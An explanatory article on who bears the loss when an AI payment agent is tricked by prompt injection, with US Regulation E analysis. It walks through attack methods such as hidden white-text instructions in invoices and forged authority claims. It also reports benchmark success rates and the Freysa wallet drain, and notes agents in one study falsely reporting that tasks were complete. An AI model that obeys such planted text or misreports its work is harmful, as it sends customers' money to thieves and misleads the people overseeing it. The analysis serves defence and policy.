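# Who bears the loss, and what can be undone, when an AI agent is tricked into sending money

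## How does an AI agent come to pay a fraudster?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person or firm without waiting for their decision at each step. Some agents now shop, pay invoices or move digital currency. The person or firm that gives an agent permission to spend is its customer, and the company that builds or runs the agent is the agent provider. In an ordinary online payment, a person looks at the amount and the payee and then clicks a button. With an agent, the payment comes instead from a system that interprets a standing set of objectives and acts within them, according to *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, a note by the British law firm Ashfords.

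In a manipulated payment, a fraudster deceives the agent into sending money, and the customer never sees the lie. Who bears the loss depends largely on rules that legislators, regulators and card networks wrote with human payers in mind.

### One invoice for $900

Arzu Abbasova outlines a case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank. A very small business lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so without the owner approving or clicking on anything.

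For example, a household or a plumber who works alone may have told an agent to pay any invoice under $1,000 (£1,000 in the UK) as it comes in. An email arrives with a $900 invoice that looks like the ones a regular supplier sends. A line at the bottom, in white text on a white background, gives a different account number for payment. A person who opened the file would notice nothing odd, but an agent that extracts the text also gets the hidden line. It takes the amount from the visible text and the account number from the hidden line. Because $900 is under the spending limit, the agent sends the payment, using the bank login or card the customer gave it. The customer may find out only when the real supplier asks for the money.

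The case is hypothetical, and agents' share of commerce is still small. RUSI reports that John Lewis, a British department store, put the share of searches coming from AI agents at 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier. The customer's chance of getting the $900 back depends a good deal on whether it is sent by bank transfer, by card or over a blockchain.

### Why the agent obeys the invoice

The technique is called prompt injection. Someone plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if its user had given the order. A language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, explains that trusted instructions and outside material enter a single row, which the same layers of the model process. The attack works because the customer's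 standing order and the fraudster's white letters sit in that row with no hard boundary between them.

Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web page box meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs the command. Programmers have largely fixed this by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database never runs that part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because inside the model there are no "data" and no "instructions", only the next token. The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. A fraudster who cannot move money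 out of the customer's account can try to trick the agent into doing it, and needs only the agent's email address to contact it.

The customer also cannot simply keep strangers' text away from the agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) observes that reading emails, web pages and records is an agent's normal work. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to open them. Security researchers call an attack through such text indirect, as opposed to a direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties in an indirect attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

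An attack can work without white letters. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as crude as a command inserted in a Wikipedia article, while the most effective ones now resemble the confidence tricks people play on each other. One attack on ChatGPT, which worked half the time in testing, was an email about a staff restructuring, written in ordinary office prose, with a line claiming that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve employee profiles. To catch this kind of attack, a filter that looks for suspicious commands has to recognize a lie, often without the context that would expose it. A friendly, visible note on the $900 invoice, saying that the supplier has moved to a new bank, might work as well as hidden text, since human bookkeepers fall for such notes too.

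An attack can also fail. OpenAI reports that its safety training leads the agent to refuse most of the attempts on ChatGPT that the company knows of. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from its success. The same distinction applies to the invoice, because hidden text in the file does not by itself prove that the text caused the payment. However, OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

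### Four ways to lose the same money

Arguments about agents and fraud often run together four situations that differ in whom the fraudster deceived, if there was a fraudster at all.

A thief who gets the customer's bank password or card number can order the $900 payment directly, without any decision by the customer or the agent. This is the clearest example of an unauthorized payment, which the law treats as made without the customer's consent or authority. The bank or card issuer normally has to refund most or all of the money.

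A fraudster can also deceive the customer, who believes a fake invoice and tells the agent to pay the new account. The agent then carries out an order the customer really gave. This is authorized push payment (APP) fraud, and the leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018 a man who claimed to work for the financial regulator persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two transfers, and she confirmed both. The court held that such an order is valid and that the bank must carry it out. A customer who orders a payment because someone deceived them still intends to make it.

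An agent can also make a mistake without being tricked, such as paying an invoice twice or misreading a digit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a Washington Post writer whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. In such cases no thief is involved, and the money is usually with a shop that can be identified and located.

The $900 invoice fits none of these descriptions. The agent the customer chose holds the credentials. Someone lied, as in Mrs Philipp's case, but the customer never heard the lie. The agent made an error, as with the price of the eggs, but here somebody else planned the error and profits from it.

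Small design details can move a loss from one category to another. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an agent that asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase. A customer who glances at the screen and approves $900 to the fraudster's account has arguably become a deceived customer, even though the same hidden text led the agent to propose the payment. If the text instead gets the agent to reveal a card number, which the thief uses a week later, the case looks like stolen credentials. Abbasova also reports a real borderline case. Fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose own site had closed, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT included some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. ChatGPT relayed the false information, but any shopper who believed it would have placed the order themselves.

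The customer's bank sees very little of this. Faulkner, chief executive of the fraud-software company Darwinium, reports in the December 2026 commentary *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the banks the company works with cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer. In the company's survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55% had already seen legitimate agents operating on customers' accounts. Darwinium sells products for this problem, which is reason for some caution about the survey. The description of the bank's position is harder to dispute, because the credentials are correct and the login doesn't show what the invoice contained.

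### Between the customer and the fraudster

A payment rail is a system that moves money, and the parties involved vary by rail. A bank transfer goes from the customer's bank, through a transfer system, to the recipient's bank. A card payment involves the bank that issued the customer's card (the issuer), the card network, and the bank that handles card payments for the merchant (the acquirer). On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, money can pass from one holder to another without a bank. The agent provider's software produces the order to pay before it reaches any of these rails, but a rail's rules mostly bind the institutions that carry out the order.

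In a push payment, the payer instructs its own bank to send money. In a pull payment, the payee's side collects the money using details the payer provided, such as a card number given to a shop. Bank transfers that settle invoices are usually pushes, and so are blockchain transfers; card payments and direct debits are pulls. The fraudster behind the $900 invoice can use either. If the hidden text contains an account number, the agent pushes the money to that account. If it contains a link to a payment page and the agent enters the customer's card number there, the fraudster pulls the money. To do that, the fraudster needs access to a merchant account with an acquirer, and the customer's bank may be able to reclaim the money from that acquirer.

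Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can withdraw a payment under the rules of the payment system. An instant transfer can reach this point within seconds, long before a customer who has delegated the payment to an agent looks at the account. A bank may still ask for the money back, but the request may fail. Barclays began trying to recall the Philipps' transfers about two months after Mrs Philipp reported the fraud, and it failed.

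Even when a payment is final, a law can require the bank to refund its customer from the bank's own funds, so finality does not determine who bears the loss. The customer may also still have a claim against the fraudster, though it may be worth little if the fraudster has disappeared. An analysis of AI purchases on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) concluded that UK law allocates losses through standards that include consent and payment rails, and that the outcomes are inconsistent.

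### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Courts developed the law of agency to decide when one person's act binds another. A principal appoints an agent (a human being or a company) to deal with third parties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definitions. An agent has actual authority to act when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's conduct.

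Implied authority is actual authority that nobody spelled out. Desai and Riedl illustrate it with an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to pick the expensive one, because the delivery was urgent and the boss gave no direction about couriers or prices.

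An agent can have apparent authority without actual authority. The UK Supreme Court illustrated the difference with the old case of Sir Harold Reckitt, who went abroad and left his solicitor, Lord Terrington, with a power to sign cheques. Reckitt told his bank that the power was to apply "without restriction". Terrington used a cheque to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that, however broad the wording, he had no actual authority to spend his client's money on himself. The car dealers could not rely on apparent authority either, because the circumstances should have made them ask questions. If nothing had looked suspicious, Reckitt might well have been bound by a payment he never wanted.

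The customer told the agent to pay invoices under $1,000 and set no rule about new account numbers. Suppliers do change banks, so one can argue that the agent had implied authority to pay a new account. One can also argue that it did not, because a careful human bookkeeper would have telephoned the supplier first, and no customer wants to pay a thief. The definition of authority also fits AI agents badly, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and AI agents, as Desai and Riedl insist, are "fundamentally software". The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a court that applies these concepts to an AI agent is reasoning by analogy.

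Apparent authority is easier to find, if a court accepts the analogy. The customer gave the agent the login, and the bank received a routine $900 order through that login. The UK Supreme Court asks whether the third party made the inquiries a reasonable person would have made in the circumstances. A bank that hasn't seen the invoice has little reason to make any inquiries.

### Consent to the agent, but not to the payment

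Payment law mostly reduces these questions to whether the customer authorized the payment. A client alert by the US law firm Goodwin, in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, describes two American tests. For electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, the law presumes authorization once the consumer has given credentials to an agent, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. A credit card payment is authorized if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The British test is whether the payer consented, and consent can be given in advance. That leaves open whether permission to pay invoices covers a payment that a fraudster's hidden text redirected.

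The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorized any individual transaction, so it is unclear which of the agent's purchases would count as unauthorized. The British government asked in its July 2026 consultation on payment services whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords.

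In the case of the $900 invoice, the customer approved the agent, said nothing about the new account, and would have refused it if asked. A test with only two answers must still classify the payment as authorized or unauthorized, and whether the customer gets a refund usually depends on that classification.

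## How easily are paying agents manipulated, and what has been lost?

How the law classifies manipulated payments matters more if agents make them often. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers or AI companies attack agents and count how many attacks succeed. Success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and what the attacker wants it to do.

### Tests on shopping agents

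*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that sorts attacks by whether they harm the shopper, a seller or the shopping platform. The agents worked in a functioning replica of an online shop. The attacker could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. For comparison, the team also tried placing attacks directly in the user's request. They wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. The agents paired each of two browsing programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

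When the malicious text sat in the shop's pages, attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent. To count as a success, the agent had to carry out the harmful act, and repeating the attacker's claims was not enough. The attacker's aim made a large difference, as these averages over the two browsing programs show:

| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
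|---|---|---|
| Buy a product of the attacker's choice | 90% | 64% |
| Change the order, such as its delivery address | 27% | 84% |
| Place extra orders for the same item | 17% | 42% |
| Post order or payment details in public | 1% | 32% |

GPT-5 almost never published payment details, but it usually bought the attacker's product. One likely reason is that buying a slightly different product is close to what the shopper asked for. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the product in one of the attacks. The attack worked in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the product was the same kind the shopper wanted, but in 31% and 28% when it came from a different category.

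The shopper's instructions mattered too. In one of the purchase attacks, the shopper had allowed the agent to buy a different item if the reviews recommended one. In an experiment on a purchase attack, removing the agent's permission to complete the transaction cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 66%. The $900 invoice resembles the cases that worked best for the attacker, because the customer wants the agent to pay it and only the account number is wrong.

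Attacks aimed at shoppers succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the shopping task in fewer than a fifth of those runs. A customer who checks only whether the agent finished the job would miss many of these attacks.

These percentages are poor estimates of what would happen to a customer today. Both models date from 2025, the researchers tested no defenses, and they selected the attacks after pilot runs. GPT-5 judged the results, although human reviewers agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. The rates may also understate the danger for more capable agents. A purchase attack worked 97% of the time when the researchers started BrowserUse directly at the malicious text, but 71% when the agent had to complete the whole task. In the full task, agents sometimes failed for unrelated reasons before they reached the malicious text, and a more competent agent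 would reach it more often.

A dishonest seller can also compete for an agent's money without hidden commands. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others invented awards or happy customers, spread scares about competitors, or used a weaker or stronger prompt injection. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

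Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, but under the stronger injection it sent an average of 1.6 of the three payments to the manipulative restaurant. Injections often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models. False awards and reviews also led the small models to send the restaurant extra payments.

Businesses could also exploit agents in the simulation without lying to them. The agents chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. The customers and businesses were synthetic. Sending a diner to the wrong restaurant is also less harmful than paying a thief, since the diner might still get a meal, but a fraudulent seller could exploit the same weaknesses.

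### Are agents getting harder to fool?

Agents can be manipulated, at least with attacks that testers already have. In an early benchmark of 1,054 cases, described by Syed and colleagues, attackers hijacked an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. More recent figures come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish on tests of their models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks from the security-testing company Gray Swan. The attacks were meant to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorized financial transactions. For GPT-6 Astra, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

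Anthropic's figures also improved. On a Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, The Decoder reported. Anthropic said resistance to prompt injection improved most in its agent safety tests. The two companies' Gray Swan results do not give a reliable ranking, because the attack sets and safeguards may differ. Both companies have since released newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model in the two academic experiments, is too old to show how well Google's current models resist manipulation.

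Opus 5's browser agent also withstood every attack in 129 test scenarios, but a sample that small can miss a low failure rate. If attackers could beat 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successful attacks about one time in 20.

A single model's resistance to manipulation can vary a lot between tasks. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for direct injection but higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. An invoice is outside content, so a low failure rate for direct injection is weak evidence that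 an agent can safely process one.

Agents also spend money wrongly when nobody has planted instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The model made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases under the default policy on asking for confirmation, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

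### Why half a percent can be a lot

An attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attacker makes 200 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A rate of 0.5% is plausible because, if attempts were independent, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts would imply roughly 0.6% per attempt.

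A failure rate that seems negligible to one customer can still make fraud profitable, because a fraudster can target many customers. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, emailing the $900 invoice to 200 small businesses whose agents pay bills would bring in one payment on average. Emailing it to 10,000 would bring in about 50 payments, or $45,000, and the extra emails would cost almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, however. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, from which the formula predicts about 95% after 15 attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate by the 200th attempt was only 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, probably because every attack fails in some scenarios while attacks succeed easily in others.

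Losses from the 10,000 invoices could come in bursts, because many of the businesses may use the same model, and wording that fools one agent will probably fool others like it. The fraudster can also buy the same agent, test invoices on it in private and send only the version that works. The average success rate from a benchmark would then be a poor guide to the losses.

### Can better training end the problem?

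In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that defenses can fully prevent these attacks. Many defenses try to separate the user's instructions from outside data and stop the agent from obeying the data. But agents often have to act on what outsiders tell them. If an email says that a department head has approved a refund, the agent needs to judge whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones.

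One study tested existing defenses on 4,200 pairs of business emails written for the purpose. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed that someone had already authorized the assistant to act. Two programs designed to detect prompt injection could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The low scores are partly due to the test's design, since the programs saw only the email and not what the user had allowed.

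The researchers also tested a model that its developers had trained to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so the model should have sent nothing. The original model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and the specially trained version replied to 88%. The training may have taught the model to resist familiar attack wording without teaching it what the user had authorized.

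In another experiment, fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant. When the researchers used an automated process that kept revising the false context, the success rate rose to 96.7%. A near-zero benchmark score therefore does not necessarily mean near-zero risk. The gains in the system cards still count, because OpenAI also trains and tests its models with an automated attacker.

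The broader impossibility argument is informal. An attacker can try to fake whatever evidence would make an action legitimate, and an agent that can't check that evidence must either accept some false claims or reject some true ones. For example, an agent that always refuses to pay a supplier's new account will leave some real bills unpaid, while one that always accepts will pay some thieves.

I find this argument persuasive for an agent that has only the text in front of it. It is weaker for a payment system that can get more evidence, for example by calling the supplier on a number the customer already had. It also sets no lower limit on how often attacks succeed, so success rates could keep falling even if the argument is right.

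### Money that agents have actually sent

Blockchains are a natural place to look for real losses. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that anyone who can use a wallet's private key can move its money, and that the transaction cannot be reversed. An attacker who persuades an agent to sign a transfer does not also need a bank's approval.

The Freysa contest of November 2024 was an early public example. Its organizers gave an AI agent control of a cryptocurrency wallet and told it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message they sent, and most of the fees went into the prize. After 481 messages had failed, the 482nd tricked the model into treating its function for sending money as one for receiving it, and the agent transferred the whole prize, about $47,000. A success rate of about 0.2% was enough to empty the wallet, although players could learn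 from earlier failures. Everyone had agreed to the game, so it was a demonstration rather than a fraud on a customer.

Counting every theft from an AI agent as manipulation would exaggerate how often agents are tricked. In March 2025 an intruder took about 55 ether, worth a little over $100,000, from AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency. Its developer said that the intruder had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued the instructions there. A thief with that access does not need to deceive the model.

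In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had real email, file storage and chat accounts, often trying to break them. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some were fooled by a false identity. Others resisted manipulation. The study was designed to find weaknesses, and it does not estimate how common they are or record customers' financial losses.

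There is very little evidence that ordinary consumers have lost money this way. Freysa's players paid to attack it, the shopping experiments used invented customers, and the RUSI commentary illustrated the danger with a hypothetical invoice.

A short list of known cases is only weak evidence that losses are rare. Banks often cannot tell an agent from its customer, so they may record a manipulated payment as another kind of fraud, or not as fraud at all. The customer may also be slow to notice. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Attack rates alone are not enough to estimate losses, because we would also need to know how many agents can spend money and how many attacks reach them.

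## Do US rules on bank transfers refund the customer?

Suppose the agent sends the $900 from an American household's checking account, and the customer asks the bank for a refund. The answer depends on whether the payment counts as authorized under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the detailed rules under it. If it does, the customer loses all $900, and if it doesn't, the customer should get back at least $850 and probably the full amount. Lawyers differ on how clear the answer is, and no US court or regulator appears to have ruled on a payment sent by a manipulated agent. Business accounts fall under a different law, which usually leaves the loss with the business.

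### What counts as unauthorized

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation E. Under its *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A transfer like Mrs Philipp's would not qualify in the US, because she sent the money herself. This gap also causes much of the dispute over refunds on Zelle, the American banks' instant payment service.

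The word "actual" helps the customer, because a transfer made with only apparent authority can still meet this definition. Credit card law is less generous, because it treats a charge made with apparent authority as authorized.

Regulation E then excludes some transfers that would otherwise qualify. Two exclusions, for fraud by the consumer and for transfers by the bank itself, are irrelevant to the invoice. The relevant one covers a transfer by someone "who was furnished the access device to the consumer's account by the consumer". An access device is a card, code or other means of getting into the account, which would include a bank login. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

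Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives a card or code to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" for transfers that exceed the authority given. For example, a woman who lends her brother a debit card to buy $50 of groceries cannot use the regulation to recover the $900 he spends on a television. She can protect herself by calling the bank to withdraw his authority before he spends more. The Act itself contains the same exclusion (CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code), so the CFPB could not remove it just by rewriting its commentary.

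### When a fraudster tricks someone out of a password

Under the official commentary, if someone obtains the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery, that person's transfers are unauthorized, even if the consumer handed the device over. The commentary treats this case differently from that of the disobedient brother.

The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* apply this to modern scams. In one example, a caller pretends to work for the consumer's bank and persuades the consumer to read out a login or a texted confirmation code. The CFPB says that a consumer deceived this way "has not furnished an access device" and that the caller's transfers are unauthorized. Under the official commentary, carelessness does not increase the consumer's liability, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the debit card.

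Two other examples are closer to the invoice, and the CFPB treats both transfers as unauthorized. In the first, a consumer gives account details to a merchant, lender or employer, and a fraudster hacks into the company's computers, steals the details and uses them. In the second, a consumer gives a debit card number to a mobile wallet provider, and a fraudster hacks into the consumer's phone and sends money with the wallet. A customer with a hijacked agent could describe their case in much the same way as the wallet example, where the consumer willingly gave card details to a company whose software makes payments and an outsider then took control of the software.

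It is uncertain how much weight a court would give these examples. The FAQs are a "compliance aid", which explains existing rules but is not itself a rule, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025). The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the FAQs are still on its website. The withdrawn documents on electronic transfers highlighted in Winston & Strawn's *Withdrawal of Regulatory Guidance, Interpretive Rules, and Other Documents* (2025) were about overdrafts.

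Courts also owe agencies less deference since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves. Gygi (2025) argues that some CFPB interpretations should still bind courts, because the Act explicitly leaves the scope of its exemptions to the agency. That argument concerns wire transfers, and it is less clear that it would apply to the meaning of "furnished" or "initiated".

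### Did the customer furnish access?

One reading of a manipulated payment, the furnished-access reading, is that the customer gave the agent the bank login, so the exclusion applies and the bank owes nothing.

It fits the text well if a company runs the agent. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and the agent provider is an organization. The customer furnished the login to the provider, whose software sent the order. The exclusion makes no exception for a person who was honest but deceived. If the customer had given the login to a human bookkeeper who fell for the fake invoice, the bank would have a good argument that the customer must bear the loss.

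If the customer runs the agent on a laptop at home with a freely available model, the customer has furnished the login to nobody, since the model is neither a human being nor an organization. But this may not help the customer much. A bank could argue that the program is only the customer's instrument, and that the customer therefore initiated the payment. A transfer the customer initiated falls outside the definition of unauthorized, so to get a refund, the customer has to show that someone else initiated it.

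A bank could also give the agent its own token, a digital key that works for the agent but not for the customer. Regulation E describes an access device as something the consumer can use to initiate transfers, so such a token might not qualify. But the exclusion in the Act is broader because it refers to a "card, code, or other means of access", and the token is a means of access.

Goodwin's alert in Mondaq adopts the furnished-access reading and calls the question between customers and their banks "largely settled". Goodwin argues that customers who share their login with anyone, including an AI agent, bear the consequences unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting that agent's orders or the bank broke its own security procedures. The alert's examples involve agents that make bad choices, such as booking a flight with too short a layover. It does not discuss an agent that takes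 orders from a thief, so its conclusion may not apply to the $900 invoice.

### Or did the fraudster initiate the payment?

The customer's best reply is that the fraudster initiated the payment by using the agent as a tool, just as a thief might use the customer's stolen password.

Most of the definition is easy to satisfy. The fraudster is someone other than the consumer and had no authority. The customer received no benefit, because the money is gone and the real supplier is still owed $900. The exclusion does not apply to the fraudster, because the customer gave the login to the agent provider, not the fraudster.

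The difficulty is that § 1005.2 does not define "initiated". In the CFPB's wallet example, the thief operates the wallet, whereas the invoice fraudster never logs in to anything. The agent was going to pay the supplier anyway, and the fraudster only changed where the money went. A bank can argue that the agent initiated the transfer and that the fraudster only lied to the agent.

If lying to an AI agent is enough to make the liar the initiator of a transfer, the same would be true of lying to a human helper, and banks would have to refund every payment by a deceived bookkeeper or son. A court might accept that result, but it would leave banks with a much narrower exclusion than the one they have relied on.

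A narrower version would separate commands from false information. It would treat hidden white text instructing the agent to use a different account like an order typed into a hacked wallet, and a visible note saying that the supplier has changed banks like a lie told to a bookkeeper. The customer would then have a better claim over the hidden command than over the note. However, the model doesn't separate commands from information, so a court would have to base the distinction on what the fraudster wrote and not on how the model processed it.

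The stolen-credentials reading would also leave out many manipulated purchases. Lande, a lawyer who advises banks, writes in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that a customer who disputes an agent's purchase will have to show that it brought no benefit. That could be hard, because the attacks that worked best on shopping agents made them buy the attacker's product, and a customer who asked for headphones and received a worse pair has still received a product. Lande also suggests that a customer may have been fraudulently induced to give the agent card details by a promise that it would not buy unwanted things. That argument requires the agent provider to have made a false promise, and an outsider's hidden text is not evidence that it did.

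Under the current wording, the furnished-access reading is easier to defend when a company runs the agent and holds the login. But the result is rather arbitrary. If hidden text makes the agent reveal the customer's debit card number and a thief spends $900 with it, the customer has a strong claim to a refund, because the case closely resembles the CFPB's example of the hacked merchant. If the text instead makes the agent send the $900 itself, the customer may get nothing.

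### What banks and regulators have said

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, held a two-day symposium on these questions in the fall of 2025 with banks, card networks, AI developers, consumer advocates and federal regulators. The resulting white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), warns that the Act's limit on consumers' losses "may not apply when agents are involved". But it does not conclude that the exclusion covers agents. It leaves open whether a customer who authorizes an agent has "provided" an access device at all, and what happens if someone compromises the agent.

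The association's members would save money if the furnished-access reading prevailed, so its doubts about that reading are stronger evidence than its support would have been. Lande, also writing for banks, focuses on the opposite worry, that banks may end up paying for the mistakes of other companies' agents. Neither source argues outright for the stolen-credentials reading.

When the white paper came out in January 2026, federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents, and the association expected no quick change. In November, the software vendor Chargeflow still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. In December, the payments trade magazine Digital Transactions (2026) described a hijacked agent making a large transfer through a login the bank had good reason to trust. It concluded that no established framework existed for dividing the loss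 among the customer, the agent's side and the bank.

Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that other major banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts altogether, and that lawyers expect lawsuits.

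A bank's terms cannot decide whether a consumer is owed a refund. The Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB's FAQs describe an attempt to restrict those rights by contract as a violation. If the furnished-access reading is right, a term that makes customers responsible for their agents adds little. If the stolen-credentials reading is right, the bank cannot use that term to refuse a refund for a hijacked agent's payment, though the term could still discourage customers from asking for one. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

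### How much the customer would get back

The customer's share of the loss from an unauthorized transfer depends on when the customer reports it and whether the access device was lost or stolen. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits.

A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or code is lost or stolen owes at most $50. A consumer who waits longer can owe up to $500, but any amount above $50 must come from transfers made after those two days that the bank shows an earlier report would have prevented.

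A separate deadline gives the consumer 60 days from the date the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorized transfer shown on it. If the consumer misses this deadline, they bear the full amount of any further unauthorized transfers made after the 60 days and before the bank learns of the problem, again provided that the bank shows a timely report would have stopped them. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper calls liability after 60 days "uncapped", which is correct for the later transfers, but the delay does not make the consumer liable for the whole of the original one.

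The $50 and $500 limits apply to a lost or stolen access device. When an agent is hijacked, the customer still has the login and the agent still has its copy, so arguably neither limit applies. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide for banks from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, includes the table that federal bank examiners use. Under that table, the consumer owes nothing for an unauthorized transfer that did not involve a lost or stolen device, if it is reported within the 60 days. A bank might reply that hijacking an agent amounts to stealing the login, so the customer owes the first $50.

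For example, the agent pays the fake $900 invoice on March 3, and the bank sends the statement on March 31, so the 60 days end on May 30. On Monday, April 12, the real supplier calls to ask for its money, and the customer realizes what happened. A customer who tells the bank by the end of Wednesday, April 14, meets the two-business-day deadline.

Now suppose the customer does nothing, and the agent pays a second fake invoice for $900 on April 20 and a third on June 7. The table shows how much of the total the customer would bear, assuming the bank can show that a prompt report would have stopped the later payments.

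| Customer tells the bank on | Total sent to the fraudster | Customer furnished access | Fraudster initiated it, login not stolen | Fraudster initiated it, login counts as stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13 | $900 | $900 | $0 | $50 |
| April 30 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $0 | $500 |
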